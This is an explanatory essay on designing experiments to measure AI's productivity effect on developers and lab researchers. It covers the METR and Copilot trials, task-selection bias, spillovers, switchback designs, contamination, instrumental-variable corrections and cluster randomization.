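METR used this design in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. On tasks where it was allowed, developers could use any tools, and mostly chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The rule for the other tasks comes close to a ban on built-in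 AI, since it excluded generative AI, including code completion by language models, but still allowed search engines.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The estimate comes from the equation

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + ε,

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. The effect of AI is *e*^β − 1. The forecasts matter because chance gave the AI group slightly harder tasks. Without that adjustment, the average times differed by 34%.

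The 19% figure is now out of date. It describes tools from the first half of 2025, used by people who knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The trial is still useful as a test of the design, partly because METR could use screen recordings to check compliance. In 54 recorded tasks where AI was forbidden, Becker and colleagues found three cases of AI use.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports data from more than 800 of its tasks. Returning developers needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers needed an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

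METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. A growing number of developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of the study can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%. If the developer keeps the big task out of the study, AI appears to cut the total from 20 hours to 18, a saving of only 10%.

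METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't. METR concluded that the estimates were probably a lower bound on AI's true effect. It has considered assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, though more people might then refuse to take part.

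The public data give some support to this reading. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pooled all the developers and found a 6% speed-up. The speed-up was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. So the missing tasks may well have been ones where AI helps more. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation and gives no margins of error, and nobody can recover the missing tasks from the data.

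Developers were already selective about tasks in the early trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a LessWrong post, a participant named Ruby says they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Ruby also reports an interval of −200% to 40% for their own speed-up. Even when comparing people with themselves gives a precise average for a group, it can reveal almost nothing about any one member.

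### How an AI task changes the next one

Even with a complete list of tasks and perfect compliance, using AI on some tasks can affect the tasks done without it. Suppose Ana uses an agent on Monday to trace a bug through the lab's training code, and the agent explains how the code saves its progress. On Tuesday, that explanation saves her an hour on a task she must do without AI. If the agent had fixed the bug without explaining the code, she might have learned less than by fixing it herself, and Tuesday's task could have taken longer.

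To check whether developers got better at using AI during the trial, Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight AI tasks that each person completed. The slowdown hardly changed. They also found no clear improvement during a developer's first 50 hours with Cursor, though the one person with more experience than that seemed to be faster with AI. These checks suggest that unfamiliar tools didn't cause the slowdown, but they don't show whether anything learned on AI tasks helped with tasks done without AI.

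Willison (2025) suggested that the developers were still climbing a steep learning curve with AI. In a reply he quotes, Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, pointed out that a lot of experience with AI might also make people worse at programming without it. The measured speed-up would then rise even if AI were no more helpful, and Rush found it hard to say what the right baseline should be. This is a bigger worry in a lab whose researchers have directed agents every day for a year or two. If Ana has forgotten how to write a data loader, her withheld tasks will take longer than they would have before she used AI.

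Fatigue can carry over as well. If directing an agent tires Ana less than writing code does, she starts her next task fresher, whether or not she is allowed to use AI for it. In the early trial, one developer felt that AI tasks took less effort, while another noticed no difference.

The most obvious spillover is through code. METR asked for "relatively independent" tasks, but it also asked developers to split large jobs into pieces of two hours or less if they could, and pieces of one job often share code. If Ana's agent writes tests for the first piece, she can use them when she does the second piece by hand.

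Suppose that a task takes Ana 60 minutes by hand or 50 with AI, and that any task takes 8 minutes less if she used AI on the one before it, because she can reuse some of that work. If a coin toss decides whether she can use AI on each task, about half of her tasks follow an AI task. Her tasks without AI then average 56 minutes and her tasks with AI average 46. The difference of 10 minutes correctly measures what AI does for a single task. But if she used AI for everything, her tasks would take 42 minutes each, and if she never used it they would take 60. The experimenters would report a saving of 18% (10 of 56 minutes) when the full saving is 30% (18 of 60). Ana's AI tasks speed up her later tasks in the same way that AI-built tools shared in a lab speed up everyone's work.

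### Does the choice of task order undermine the result?

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different problem with METR's early trial in July 2025. METR randomized which tasks got AI, but the developers knew which tasks allowed it when they chose what order to do them in. A task's place in that order can affect how long it takes, because people get tired or get used to a new tool. Recht argued that this breaks the no-interference assumption. It also undermines METR's equation, because ε then contains the effects of the developers' choices and can't be independent of which tasks had AI. He would have preferred METR to publish the data with simple averages and standard deviations, and to claim less precision.

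How much harm this does depends on how developers order their tasks. Suppose Ana does two tasks a day and AI makes no difference to either. The first takes her 60 minutes, and the second takes 70 because she is tired. If she ignores whether AI is allowed when she orders them, tasks with AI and tasks without it both average 65 minutes. Her tiredness makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

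Now suppose she prefers to do withheld tasks first, while she is fresh. If a coin toss decides whether each of the day's two tasks has AI, she has one of each kind on half of all days. Withheld tasks then average 62.5 minutes and AI tasks 67.5, so AI appears to slow her down by 8%. If she had a long list of tasks to choose from, she could do one of each kind every day, and the false slowdown would reach 17%. This is interference in the strict sense, because the time she needs for a withheld task depends on whether the day's other task has AI.

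METR doesn't seem to have answered Recht directly, but Becker and colleagues had already described almost the same scenario in the paper. No developer reported saving the tasks without AI for when they had a lot of energy, though METR couldn't see the developers' entire workflow and so couldn't fully rule this out.

An order effect could in principle explain most of the 19% slowdown, but only if nearly every developer had a strong habit that none of them mentioned. A much weaker order effect could still have mattered, because the confidence interval began at only 2%. Recht's objection therefore does more damage to the claim that AI slowed these developers down at all than to the weaker claim that it fell far short of the 24% time saving they had forecast.

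Future experimenters could prevent most of this by waiting until Ana starts a task to tell her whether she may use AI. She couldn't then sort her tasks by condition, though she might abandon a task as soon as she learned its condition. METR has since published the data from both trials, so critics can try their own analyses.

### Working on something else while an agent runs

While an agent works alone for 40 minutes, Ana can do another task. This hardly mattered in the early trial, where developers in a sample of recorded AI tasks spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI, or around five minutes of a two-hour task. In the later trial, some developers told METR that they often did unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

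Suppose Ana has an AI task and a withheld task, and each would take her 60 minutes without AI. At 9:00 she starts the AI task and spends 20 minutes giving an agent instructions and files. The agent then works until 10:00. Ana starts the withheld task at 9:20, but the agent's messages keep breaking her concentration, so the task takes her 70 minutes instead of 60 and she finishes at 10:30.

| Comparison | AI task | Withheld task | Apparent saving |
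|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time from start to finish | 60 min | 70 min | 14% |
| Ana's attention | 20 min | 70 min | 71% |
| Ana's attention if she did each task in isolation | 20 min | 60 min | 67% |

The first two results come from the same morning, and experimenters could report either one depending on what they told Ana to write down. Both differ from the time she actually saved, which was 30 minutes, or half the time one task takes by hand. The two tasks together would have taken her 120 minutes by hand, and she finished them in 90. The agent saved her 40 minutes of work, but its messages took up 10.

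Clock time understates the gain because it counts the agent's 40 minutes as time spent using AI, even though Ana was busy with something else. Attention time overstates the gain because the 10 minutes she lost to interruptions make the withheld task look slower. The isolated comparison leaves out both the interruptions and the benefit of doing other work while the agent runs. If Ana had watched the agent until 10:00, AI would have saved her no clock time.

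In the early trial, METR told developers to count only active time. The examples in the instructions covered work spread over a week and waits for a reviewer, so a developer waiting for an agent would have had to guess whether to count that time. Before the study, Ruby often opened social media while a prompt was running and stayed there long after it had finished, although they were more disciplined as a participant. A developer who logged active time honestly would leave out those minutes, even though they delay the work.

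The simplest remedy is to make people do one task at a time. This makes the time spent on each task easy to measure, but it is an unusual way to work and removes much of the benefit of having several agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) instead adds up each person's time over the day. It uses 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026. It measures time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, and it counts each window once however many agents were running. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand.

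The estimated time to do the tasks by hand was about 1.5 to 13 times the time they took with AI, depending on the person. The person with the largest saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, and the other six ran between 1.05 and 1.52. The note suggests that trials which assign tasks one at a time may therefore understate what AI can do, and that future trials should let people work on several tasks at once or give them larger ones.

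Adding up the day avoids the problem of dividing Ana's minutes between tasks. But the analysis has no withheld tasks, so the result depends on the estimate of how long the work would take by hand, which was usually longer than people's own estimates in the 34 cases that METR checked. Some of the work was also low in value and wouldn't have been done without AI. METR treats the figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The measure of time is also rough, because a single message counts as ten minutes and half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing counts as nothing. The person who ran the most agents may also have had work that was well suited to agents.

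### Switching AI on and off for whole periods

Experimenters can keep the daily totals and still have a comparison without AI by assigning AI to periods instead of tasks. In a switchback experiment, they repeatedly turn a treatment on and off for the same person or group and compare the periods. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, note that psychologists and biostatisticians regularly use such designs to study a single person, and that earlier researchers used one to compare algorithms with people at making large financial trades.

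A switchback can also deal with some of the spillovers between colleagues. If Ana and Ben switch together, the experimenters can measure Ana's output when both have AI and when neither does. They could observe neither case if a coin toss decided which of the two got AI.

Precision is more of a problem. As Bojinov and colleagues explain, it depends on the number of assignments, so estimates from switchbacks tend to vary a lot. If a team switches every four weeks, the experimenters get only 13 periods a year, even if the team completes hundreds of tasks. With so few periods, chance events can seriously distort the estimate. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists simultaneous interventions as a source of error alongside carry-over, and such interventions are common in an AI lab. If the lab doubles its computing power during a period with AI, the extra experiments will look like an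 effect of AI.

In a switchback, the effects of one period can carry over into the next. Suppose Ana's team produces 100 units a week once it has settled into working without AI and 140 once it has settled into working with it, but 120 in the first week after any switch. When AI goes away, the team can still use its agents' half-finished work, and when AI comes back, people need time to get their agents going again. The measured effect of AI then depends on how often the team switches.

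| Schedule | Weekly output with AI | Weekly output without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every week | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Switch every 2 weeks | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| Switch every 4 weeks | 135 | 105 | 30 |
| Switch every 4 weeks, ignore the first week | 140 | 100 | 40 |

The last row uses a gap, or burn-in period. The team works as usual in the week after a switch, but the experimenters discard that week's data. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) works out how much this helps when the influence of an action at time *t* on a later time *t*′ fades as exp[−(*t*′ − *t*)/*t*_mix], where a larger constant *t*_mix means slower fading. For an experiment of length *T*, the error of a standard switchback can't shrink faster than 1/∛*T*, so experimenters need at least eight times as much data to halve it. With a suitable gap, the error shrinks like √(log *T*/*T*), almost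 as fast as in an ordinary experiment, where four times as much data halves the error.

To choose a gap, experimenters have to know how long carry-over lasts. Bojinov and colleagues propose estimating this with a series of specially designed switchbacks. Longer carry-over can leave much less usable data. Suppose it lasts two weeks and the experimenters toss a coin every week to choose the condition. A week then shows the full effect of its condition only if the two weeks before it had the same one, which happens a quarter of the time. A year of work would yield about 12 usable weeks, so it is better to keep each condition in place for longer.

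People can also move work between periods on purpose. If Ana knows on Thursday that she will get AI back on Monday, she has a good reason to postpone a data migration that would go much faster with an agent. The period without AI then looks less productive, and the next one looks more productive. Leaving a gap after the switch doesn't fix this, because she postponed the work before the switch. The lab could keep the schedule secret, but researchers who might lose AI at any moment would probably hurry to do the work that suits AI while they still have it.

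### Why gaps can't remove code that lasts

A week's gap helps with effects that fade within about a week, such as those of tiredness and half-finished drafts. But a data loader that Ben's agent writes during a period with AI is still in the codebase after the gap, and Ana uses it when AI is off.

In the invented lab, where AI-built tools add 30 units to each researcher's output and lose 5% of their value each month, a two-week gap removes only about 2.5% of that value. The value would take nearly four years to fall to a tenth of its original level. If the whole lab switched AI on and off together, output in the first periods with and without AI would differ by about 40 units per researcher instead of the true 70, much as it would on the first day of a permanent shutdown. A one-week gap and a four-week gap would give nearly the same result.

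Running the experiment for longer doesn't help. If AI is off half the time, agents add new tools at half the usual rate, and over several years the value of the stock of tools falls from 30 units toward 15. Output then settles near 155 with AI and 115 without it. The difference is still 40, and by then the periods with AI no longer represent a lab that uses AI all the time. Rolling the code back at every switch would also remove work that people had done by hand, as freezing it would.

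## What does randomizing individual researchers measure?

If a coin toss decides whether Ana has AI for everything she does over three months, her tasks with AI can't speed up or interrupt her tasks without it, because she has only one kind. She also can't favor one condition when she decides what to do first. In the earlier example where each AI task shortened the next one, randomizing tasks showed a saving of 18% instead of the correct 30%. Comparing researchers who use AI throughout with similar researchers who never use it would give 30%.

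Researchers assigned to work without AI are still affected by their earlier use of it. They can use tests and scripts that their agents wrote the month before, and they may not regain lost programming skills before the experiment ends.

Individual assignment also leaves every route for spillovers between colleagues open. Ana still runs Ben's data loader, reads his results, reviews his agents' code and waits behind their jobs. The comparison therefore estimates the direct effect in a lab where most people have AI, which is 40 units in the invented lab. Some of these spillovers may grow when AI is withheld for longer. A researcher who loses AI for one task can manage without it, but if Ana loses it for three months, she has more reason to ask Ben for help, and her manager has more reason to give the data migrations to somebody else.

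### Fewer missing tasks, more missing people

In February 2026, METR expected that switching its trials to randomizing individual developers would reduce some of the selection bias in tasks, but worsen the selection bias in developers and make an effect harder to detect.

A developer with AI for the whole study has no reason to hide a task that would take 20 hours by hand. A developer without it might still put the task off until the study ends, so the time per finished task could be misleading. Measuring the value of everything a researcher produces during the study is safer, because a postponed project then counts as missing output.

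Participants are harder to recruit and keep when researchers are randomized instead of tasks. Someone who refuses to do half their tasks without AI is unlikely to accept a random assignment that could take it away for all of them. Imagine a lab where AI doubles the output of half the researchers and adds 20% for the rest, an average gain of 60%. If the first half refuse to take part, the experimenters will find a gain of 20%. A company could enroll everyone, but people could still take leave, quit or use AI anyway. Dropping out after assignment is a bigger problem than refusing to join, because those who leave would mostly be researchers assigned to work without AI, and the two groups would no longer be alike. METR also suggested shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance.

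Randomizing researchers is less precise than randomizing tasks. In the earlier invented example, it took about seven times as many researchers to get the same precision. Withholding AI from only a few of them reduces precision further. A lab of 300 that withholds AI from 30 gets about as much precision as an experiment with 108 people split evenly.

### The Copilot trials

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide whether and how widely to adopt Copilot. Only Accenture assigned every participant individually.

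| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of assignment | 616 developers individually, 1,130 by team | 320 developers individually | 3,054 developers by team |
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Who got access first | 50.4% of developers | 61.3% of developers | Teams with the earliest random dates |
| When the others got access | April 2023, earlier than planned | December 2023 | Within about six weeks |

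Cui and colleagues pooled the three trials and estimated that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

Microsoft's control group didn't stay without Copilot for as long as planned. Only 8.5% of the treated developers signed up in the first two weeks, and uptake reached 42.5% only after reminder emails in February. By then developers had heard more about AI coding tools, and people in the control group were asking for access, some because their teams were building AI products. Microsoft soon gave the control group access, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed greatly for only a short time. In a frontier lab, researchers in the control group would lose a tool they already relied on, so they would probably start asking for access on the first day.

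Only ten people in Microsoft's control group and one in Accenture's used Copilot early. But the usage records covered just Copilot, so they wouldn't show whether a developer used ChatGPT, which came out nearly three months into Microsoft's trial.

Cui and colleagues don't discuss or test for spillovers between developers, though their appendix gives reasons to expect some. Microsoft's developers share codebases, and a colleague has to approve each pull request. Cui and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 36% of the company's developers reviewed code several times a day. A control developer could therefore lose time reviewing code written with Copilot, and the number of pull requests a treated developer completed depended on whether colleagues were free to review them.

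The spillovers may still have been small, because little more than a fifth of the participants were using Copilot when Microsoft opened access to everyone, and an autocomplete tool can't build a data loader overnight on its own. These reasons mostly don't apply to a lab where 90% of researchers direct agents.

Microsoft assigned some developers individually and others by team, and these two kinds of assignment measure different effects. Developers assigned individually differ from their comparison group, on average, only in their own access, while those assigned by team also have teammates in the same condition. In the invented lab where *c* = 30, if all spillovers stayed within teams, the first comparison would give 40 and the second 70. A single estimate that combined both groups would fall somewhere between the two. Comparing the two groups could have provided a rough test for spillovers,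 although developers assigned by team may have done different work.

### How contamination shrinks the measured effect

Contamination alone makes the measured effect of AI smaller. Suppose a lab has no spillovers, and its researchers average 100 units of output without AI and 140 with it. If 30% of the researchers assigned to work without AI secretly use it and get its full benefit, their group averages 112 units. The measured difference is then 28 units instead of 40, and the ratio is 1.25 instead of 1.40.

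In general, let μ be average output without AI, δ the amount that AI adds, and *k* the fraction of withheld researchers who get the full effect. The measured difference is

(μ + δ) − (μ + *k*δ) = (1 − *k*)δ.

A smaller difference is harder to tell apart from chance. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2σ²(*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of output and the two *z* terms depend on how often the experimenters will accept a false alarm or a missed effect. Replacing δ with (1 − *k*)δ multiplies *n* by 1/(1 − *k*)².

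| Withheld researchers who get the full effect (*k*) | Measured difference (true value 40) | People needed for every 100 without contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 10% | 36 | 123 |
| 20% | 32 | 156 |
| 30% | 28 | 204 |
| 50% | 20 | 400 |

Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues (2021), in *Contamination*, extend the formula to people who get only part of the benefit. If 30% of the withheld group cheat and each gets half the effect, *k* is 0.15. They also warn that the formula underestimates the number of people needed when effects are large, because output varies more in a group that mixes cheaters and non-cheaters. If AI raised output by one standard deviation, 30% contamination would require about 2.3 times as many people, rather than the formula's 2.04.

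A bigger sample restores the experiment's power but leaves the estimate too small. Suppose the experimenters measure the difference of 28 with a standard error of 10. Their 95% interval runs from about 8 to 48, which includes the true value of 40. With four times as many people, the interval runs from about 18 to 38 and excludes the true value.

Nobody has published a contamination rate for a withholding experiment in an AI lab. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers mental health trials, found that typically about one in eight people in the control group received the treatment. At that rate, the measured effect would shrink by an eighth, and the experiment would need about 31% more people to detect it as reliably. The rate could well be higher in an AI lab.

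### Correcting for recorded contamination

Even if experimenters know who used AI despite being assigned to work without it, they can't drop those people or count them as AI users without undoing the randomization. *Instrumental Variables in Randomized Trials* (Angrist, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma in medicine. Comparing people by assignment dilutes the measured effect, while comparing them by the treatment they received introduces selection bias.

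They solve this by using the random assignment as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether people use AI but has no other connection to their output. The experimenters divide the difference in average output between the groups by the difference in the share of people using AI. In the example, everyone in the treated group and 30% of the withheld group use AI, which gives 28/(1 − 0.3) = 40.

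The result is the average effect for researchers whose use of AI depended on the coin toss. It leaves out those who would use AI whatever the rule. If they cheat because AI helps them most, the average effect for the whole lab is higher. The calculation also requires a complete record of the cheating. If the logs include only half of it, the experimenters will divide 28 by 0.85 and get 33.

Cui and colleagues used this correction mainly because so many developers in the treated group never tried Copilot, which also shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the correction multiplied both the estimate and its standard error by almost six. It removes the bias from incomplete compliance but does not restore the lost precision.

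In the lab where *c* = 30, the correction gives only the direct effect. If the company withholds AI from a tenth of its researchers and 30% of them cheat, 93% of the lab uses AI. Researchers assigned AI average 167.9 units, and those assigned to work without it average 139.9. The difference is 28 and the corrected figure is 40, but AI's total effect is 70.

Spillovers can also make the corrected figure misestimate the direct effect. The correction depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that Ana's assignment affects her output only through her own use of AI. This assumption fails if colleagues treat her differently because she is in the withheld group. Suppose the true direct effect is 40 units, and colleagues' agents do favors that add 10 units to the output of each withheld researcher who follows the rules. The measured difference falls from 28 to 21, and the corrected effect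 is 30. If managers instead move valuable work away from these researchers and each loses 10 units, the measured difference rises to 35 and the corrected effect is 50. The logs of who used AI are identical in both cases.

The restriction can fail less noticeably if one person's access changes whether others use AI. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Vazquez-Bare, 2020) studies this problem in pairs of people. For instance, if giving Ana access leads Ben to start using AI half the time, and his use adds 30 units to her output, the method gives 40 + 15 = 55, which is neither the direct effect of 40 nor the total. The paper shows that even the uncorrected comparison is then no longer a lower bound, and that it can be zero when none of the underlying effects is zero.

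Assigning whole teams creates a similar problem. According to *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018), the standard correction for noncompliance then mixes effects on different kinds of people, because those who never take the treatment are still affected through others in their group. Cui and colleagues assume that assignment has no effect on developers who don't adopt Copilot, which is hard to guarantee for someone whose five teammates are all using it.

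Statisticians have partial remedies. Vazquez-Bare's method can recover the direct effect for people whose own use follows their assignment, if their partner has no access and nobody assigned to go without can get the treatment elsewhere. Contamination violates the second condition. Nibbering and Oosterveen's (2025) method, in *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference*, allows for contamination but gives only a range for each effect. It also requires each person to have a few known peers, which is unrealistic in a lab where hundreds of people share a codebase. Both methods record only whether a colleague uses AI. Ben uses it every day anyway, so his record would look the same whether or not he used it to help Ana.

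### The medical case for accepting some contamination

Medical researchers often try to prevent contamination by assigning whole clinics or schools to one condition. In *Contamination in trials* (*BMJ*, 2001), Torgerson argued that they should do this less often. People in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that assigns groups usually needs more participants. The conditions can also end up with different kinds of people if participants know their group's assignment before they agree to take part.

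Torgerson's main example is a trial of counseling for people at high risk of heart disease. To detect a fall in smoking from 50% to 41%, the trial needed 2,000 people because it assigned them in groups. Assigning them individually would have required 1,282. With 2,000 people assigned individually, the trial could have detected a fall as small as 7 points, so it could still have detected the original 9-point fall with 20% contamination. In the actual trial, nearly twice as many people joined the control condition as the counseling condition, and those who joined the counseling condition already smoked less. Torgerson concluded that assigning groups usually requires fewer participants than assigning individuals only when contamination exceeds about 30%.

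Hemming and colleagues worked out the break-even point for a wider range of designs. If a twentieth of the variation in outcomes lies between groups, individual assignment can tolerate about 20% contamination with groups of ten, and about 80% with groups of 500, before it needs more people than group assignment. They also reexamined a Ugandan trial of a drug to prevent heavy bleeding after home births, which assigned six health facilities rather than individuals. They estimate that individual assignment could have tolerated about 50% contamination without needing a larger sample, and would have avoided the signs of biased recruitment they found in the trial. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* also found, using simulations, that individual assignment was usually more powerful despite contamination, and that assigning groups did not always reduce bias.

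The argument works best when experimenters mainly want to know whether a treatment helps, because a diluted effect that is clearly above zero still answers that question. Torgerson warned that a diluted effect could be statistically significant and still look too small to matter, which is a more serious problem when a decision depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a lab has promised extra safeguards if AI doubles its researchers' output. AI actually multiplies output by 2.2, but 30% of the withheld group use it anyway. Even with no spillovers, the experimenters will find a ratio of 220/136, or about 1.6, and the lab will conclude that it is well below the threshold. In a drug trial, an underestimate is usually the cautious error, but here it would delay the safeguards.

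The medical case for randomizing individuals is also weaker in a lab because it rests partly on avoiding recruitment bias, which is mostly not a problem there. Hemming and colleagues point out that this bias doesn't affect trials that enroll people before assigning groups, and a company already has a list of its researchers. They also call the estimate from randomizing individuals a lower bound only if contamination runs in one direction and there are no other biases. If AI agents crowd researchers without AI out of the computing queue, the estimate could exceed the true effect. Hemming and colleagues consider assigning groups the only feasible choice when a treatment's indirect effects matter as well as its direct ones.

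## When is it better to randomize teams or project clusters?

Cluster randomization assigns the same condition to everyone in a cluster, such as a team or a group of linked projects. Suppose Ana and Ben are on the same team, and one coin toss decides whether the whole team has AI. Ana finishes 12 experiments a month if the team keeps AI and 6 if it doesn't. Across many such teams, the average difference between the two conditions approaches the total effect.

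Randomizing whole teams prevents several kinds of spillover to researchers without AI. Ben can't ask an agent about Ana's crashed run, because he has no agent either. Her other teammates also work without AI, so it doesn't speed up the code they send her for review or the results they post. Her manager can't give her data migration to a teammate who would finish it in two hours with AI. The rule is also easier to follow, because nobody has to refuse to use AI for a teammate. But AI use in the rest of the lab can still affect the team through shared code, pipelines, the computing queue and colleagues on other teams.

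Like Torgerson, *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises medical researchers to assign individuals wherever they can, but it accepts contamination and an interest in the total effect as reasons to assign clusters instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists cluster randomization as one remedy for spillovers in AI trials. The design is more useful to a forecaster who needs the total effect than to a manager choosing tools for one person.

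### Should clusters follow the organization chart?

Reporting teams are the easiest clusters to use because the lab already has a list of them. But who manages whom may have little to do with whose work affects whose. Suppose Ana reports to the head of the data team but spends most of her week on an evaluation project with Ben, who reports to someone else. She runs his scoring code, he reviews her changes, and they talk every day. If Ben's team is randomly assigned to work with AI and Ana's to work without it, Ana and her closest collaborator are in opposite conditions.

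The lab could instead draw clusters from records of how people depend on each other:

- code imports, which show whose files each researcher's runs execute
- reviews, which show who checks whose changes
- messages, which show who answers whose questions
- pipelines, which show whose projects use the output of the same standing agents

No single kind of record is enough, because imports don't capture advice, reviews may go to whoever is free, and people may message each other about things other than work. The experimenters would have to combine the records into one network and decide how much weight to give each kind of link. They should use records from before the experiment, since losing AI may change whom people ask for help.

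Experimenters can then check how well any proposed clusters fit by calculating the share of each person's links that lead outside the cluster and averaging it over everyone, as *Causal clustering* (Viviano, Lei and colleagues, 2023) does. Existing units such as villages or schools may be too small to contain the interactions that matter, or so large that there are only a few to randomize. The paper uses data on social ties in rural Chinese villages to show how experimenters can judge such units and build better ones when ties cross their borders. A lab could use the same measure to compare its reporting teams with its project groups before withholding AI from anyone.

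### Graph cluster randomization, step by step

*Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) develops a full procedure for social networks. In a lab, it would work as follows.

1. Draw the network of who affects whom.
2. Decide when a researcher counts as working in an all-AI lab, or in an AI-free one. A strict condition is that the researcher and every direct contact are in the same condition. A looser one requires only, say, three quarters of the contacts to match.
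3. Divide the network into clusters with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Toss a coin for each cluster.
5. Compare the researchers who meet the condition for an all-AI lab with those who meet it for an AI-free lab, giving more weight to people who were unlikely to meet it.

Clusters matter because individual coin tosses almost never satisfy the strict condition. If Ana has ten close colleagues, she counts as working in an all-AI lab only if all eleven tosses assign AI, a 1 in 2,048 chance. In a lab of 200 people like her, the experimenters would probably have nobody to compare. If she and her colleagues fall into three clusters, only three tosses have to assign AI, and her chance rises to 1 in 8. About 25 people would then count as working in an all-AI lab, and about 25 in a no-AI lab.

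The weights correct for differences in those chances. Ana counts eight times if she meets the condition, while a colleague whose contacts are all in one cluster has a chance of one in two and counts twice. Without weights, people in close-knit groups would dominate the comparison. In symbols, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*Y*ᵢ·1(*i* meets the all-AI condition)/*p*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ·1(*i* meets the AI-free condition)/*q*ᵢ],

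where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are researcher *i*'s chances of meeting each condition, and 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. It is right on average if the experimenters chose the correct condition in step 2. If people two links away also affect Ana, they didn't.

Ugander and colleagues use a ring of people, each linked to the neighbor on either side, to show how cluster size affects precision. They use the strict condition and assume that everyone responds equally to the treatment. The variance of the estimate is then proportional to 7.5 if each person gets a separate coin toss, and to *c*/2 + 2 + 4/*c* if blocks of *c* ≥ 2 neighbors share one. That is 5 for pairs, 4.8 for blocks of three and 6.5 for blocks of eight. The best block size is three, the same as the size of each neighborhood (a person plus two neighbors). Variance is higher with smaller blocks because too few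 people meet the condition, and with larger blocks because there are too few separate coin tosses.

Eckles and colleagues doubt that such conditions are realistic. They simulated networks of 1,000 people with about ten links each. To build clusters, they picked a person at random, set aside everyone within two links, and repeated this until nobody was left. They then grouped each person with the nearest person picked. In a closely knit network with fairly strong peer effects, randomizing these clusters and simply comparing averages cut the typical error by about 40% relative to randomizing individuals. When peer effects were weak, randomizing clusters reduced the error only slightly and sometimes increased it.

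They also tried counting only people with at least three quarters of their contacts in the same condition. This reduced the bias further but discarded so much data that the error often grew. With individual assignment and weaker peer effects, the error became almost five times as large. A lab can include far fewer than 1,000 researchers, so it would probably do better to design its clusters carefully and then compare plain averages.

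### How much does leakage reduce the estimate?

No clusters in a real lab will be completely separate. Let *w* be the fraction of a researcher's exposure to colleagues' AI that comes from inside the cluster. In the invented lab,

*Y* = 100 + 40*z* + 30*s*,

where *s* is now the share of colleagues who have AI, with each colleague weighted by how much their work affects this researcher. Suppose a coin toss for each cluster gives AI to half of them on average. Whatever happens to Ana's cluster, half of her exposure from outside it then comes from people with AI. If her cluster has AI, *s* = *w* + (1 − *w*)/2. If it doesn't, *s* = (1 − *w*)/2. The average outputs are

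with AI: 140 + 30[*w* + (1 − *w*)/2]

without AI: 100 + 30(1 − *w*)/2

and the difference is 40 + 30*w*. The outside exposure cancels because it is the same in both groups.

| Clusters | *w* | Output with AI | Output without AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual assignment | 0 | 155 | 115 | 40 | 1.35 |
| Reporting teams that fit poorly | 0.35 | 160.3 | 109.8 | 50.5 | 1.46 |
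| Clusters based on dependence | 0.6 | 164 | 106 | 58 | 1.55 |
| Completely separate clusters | 1 | 170 | 100 | 70 | 1.70 |

At *w* = 0.6, the experiment recovers 18 of the 30 units that individual assignment misses. Eckles and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the effect of one person on another can differ for each pair. If these effects are additive, the estimate includes the effects of people's own access and of access by others in their cluster, but not of access by people outside it. Clustering people who rarely work together would therefore capture almost none of the spillover.

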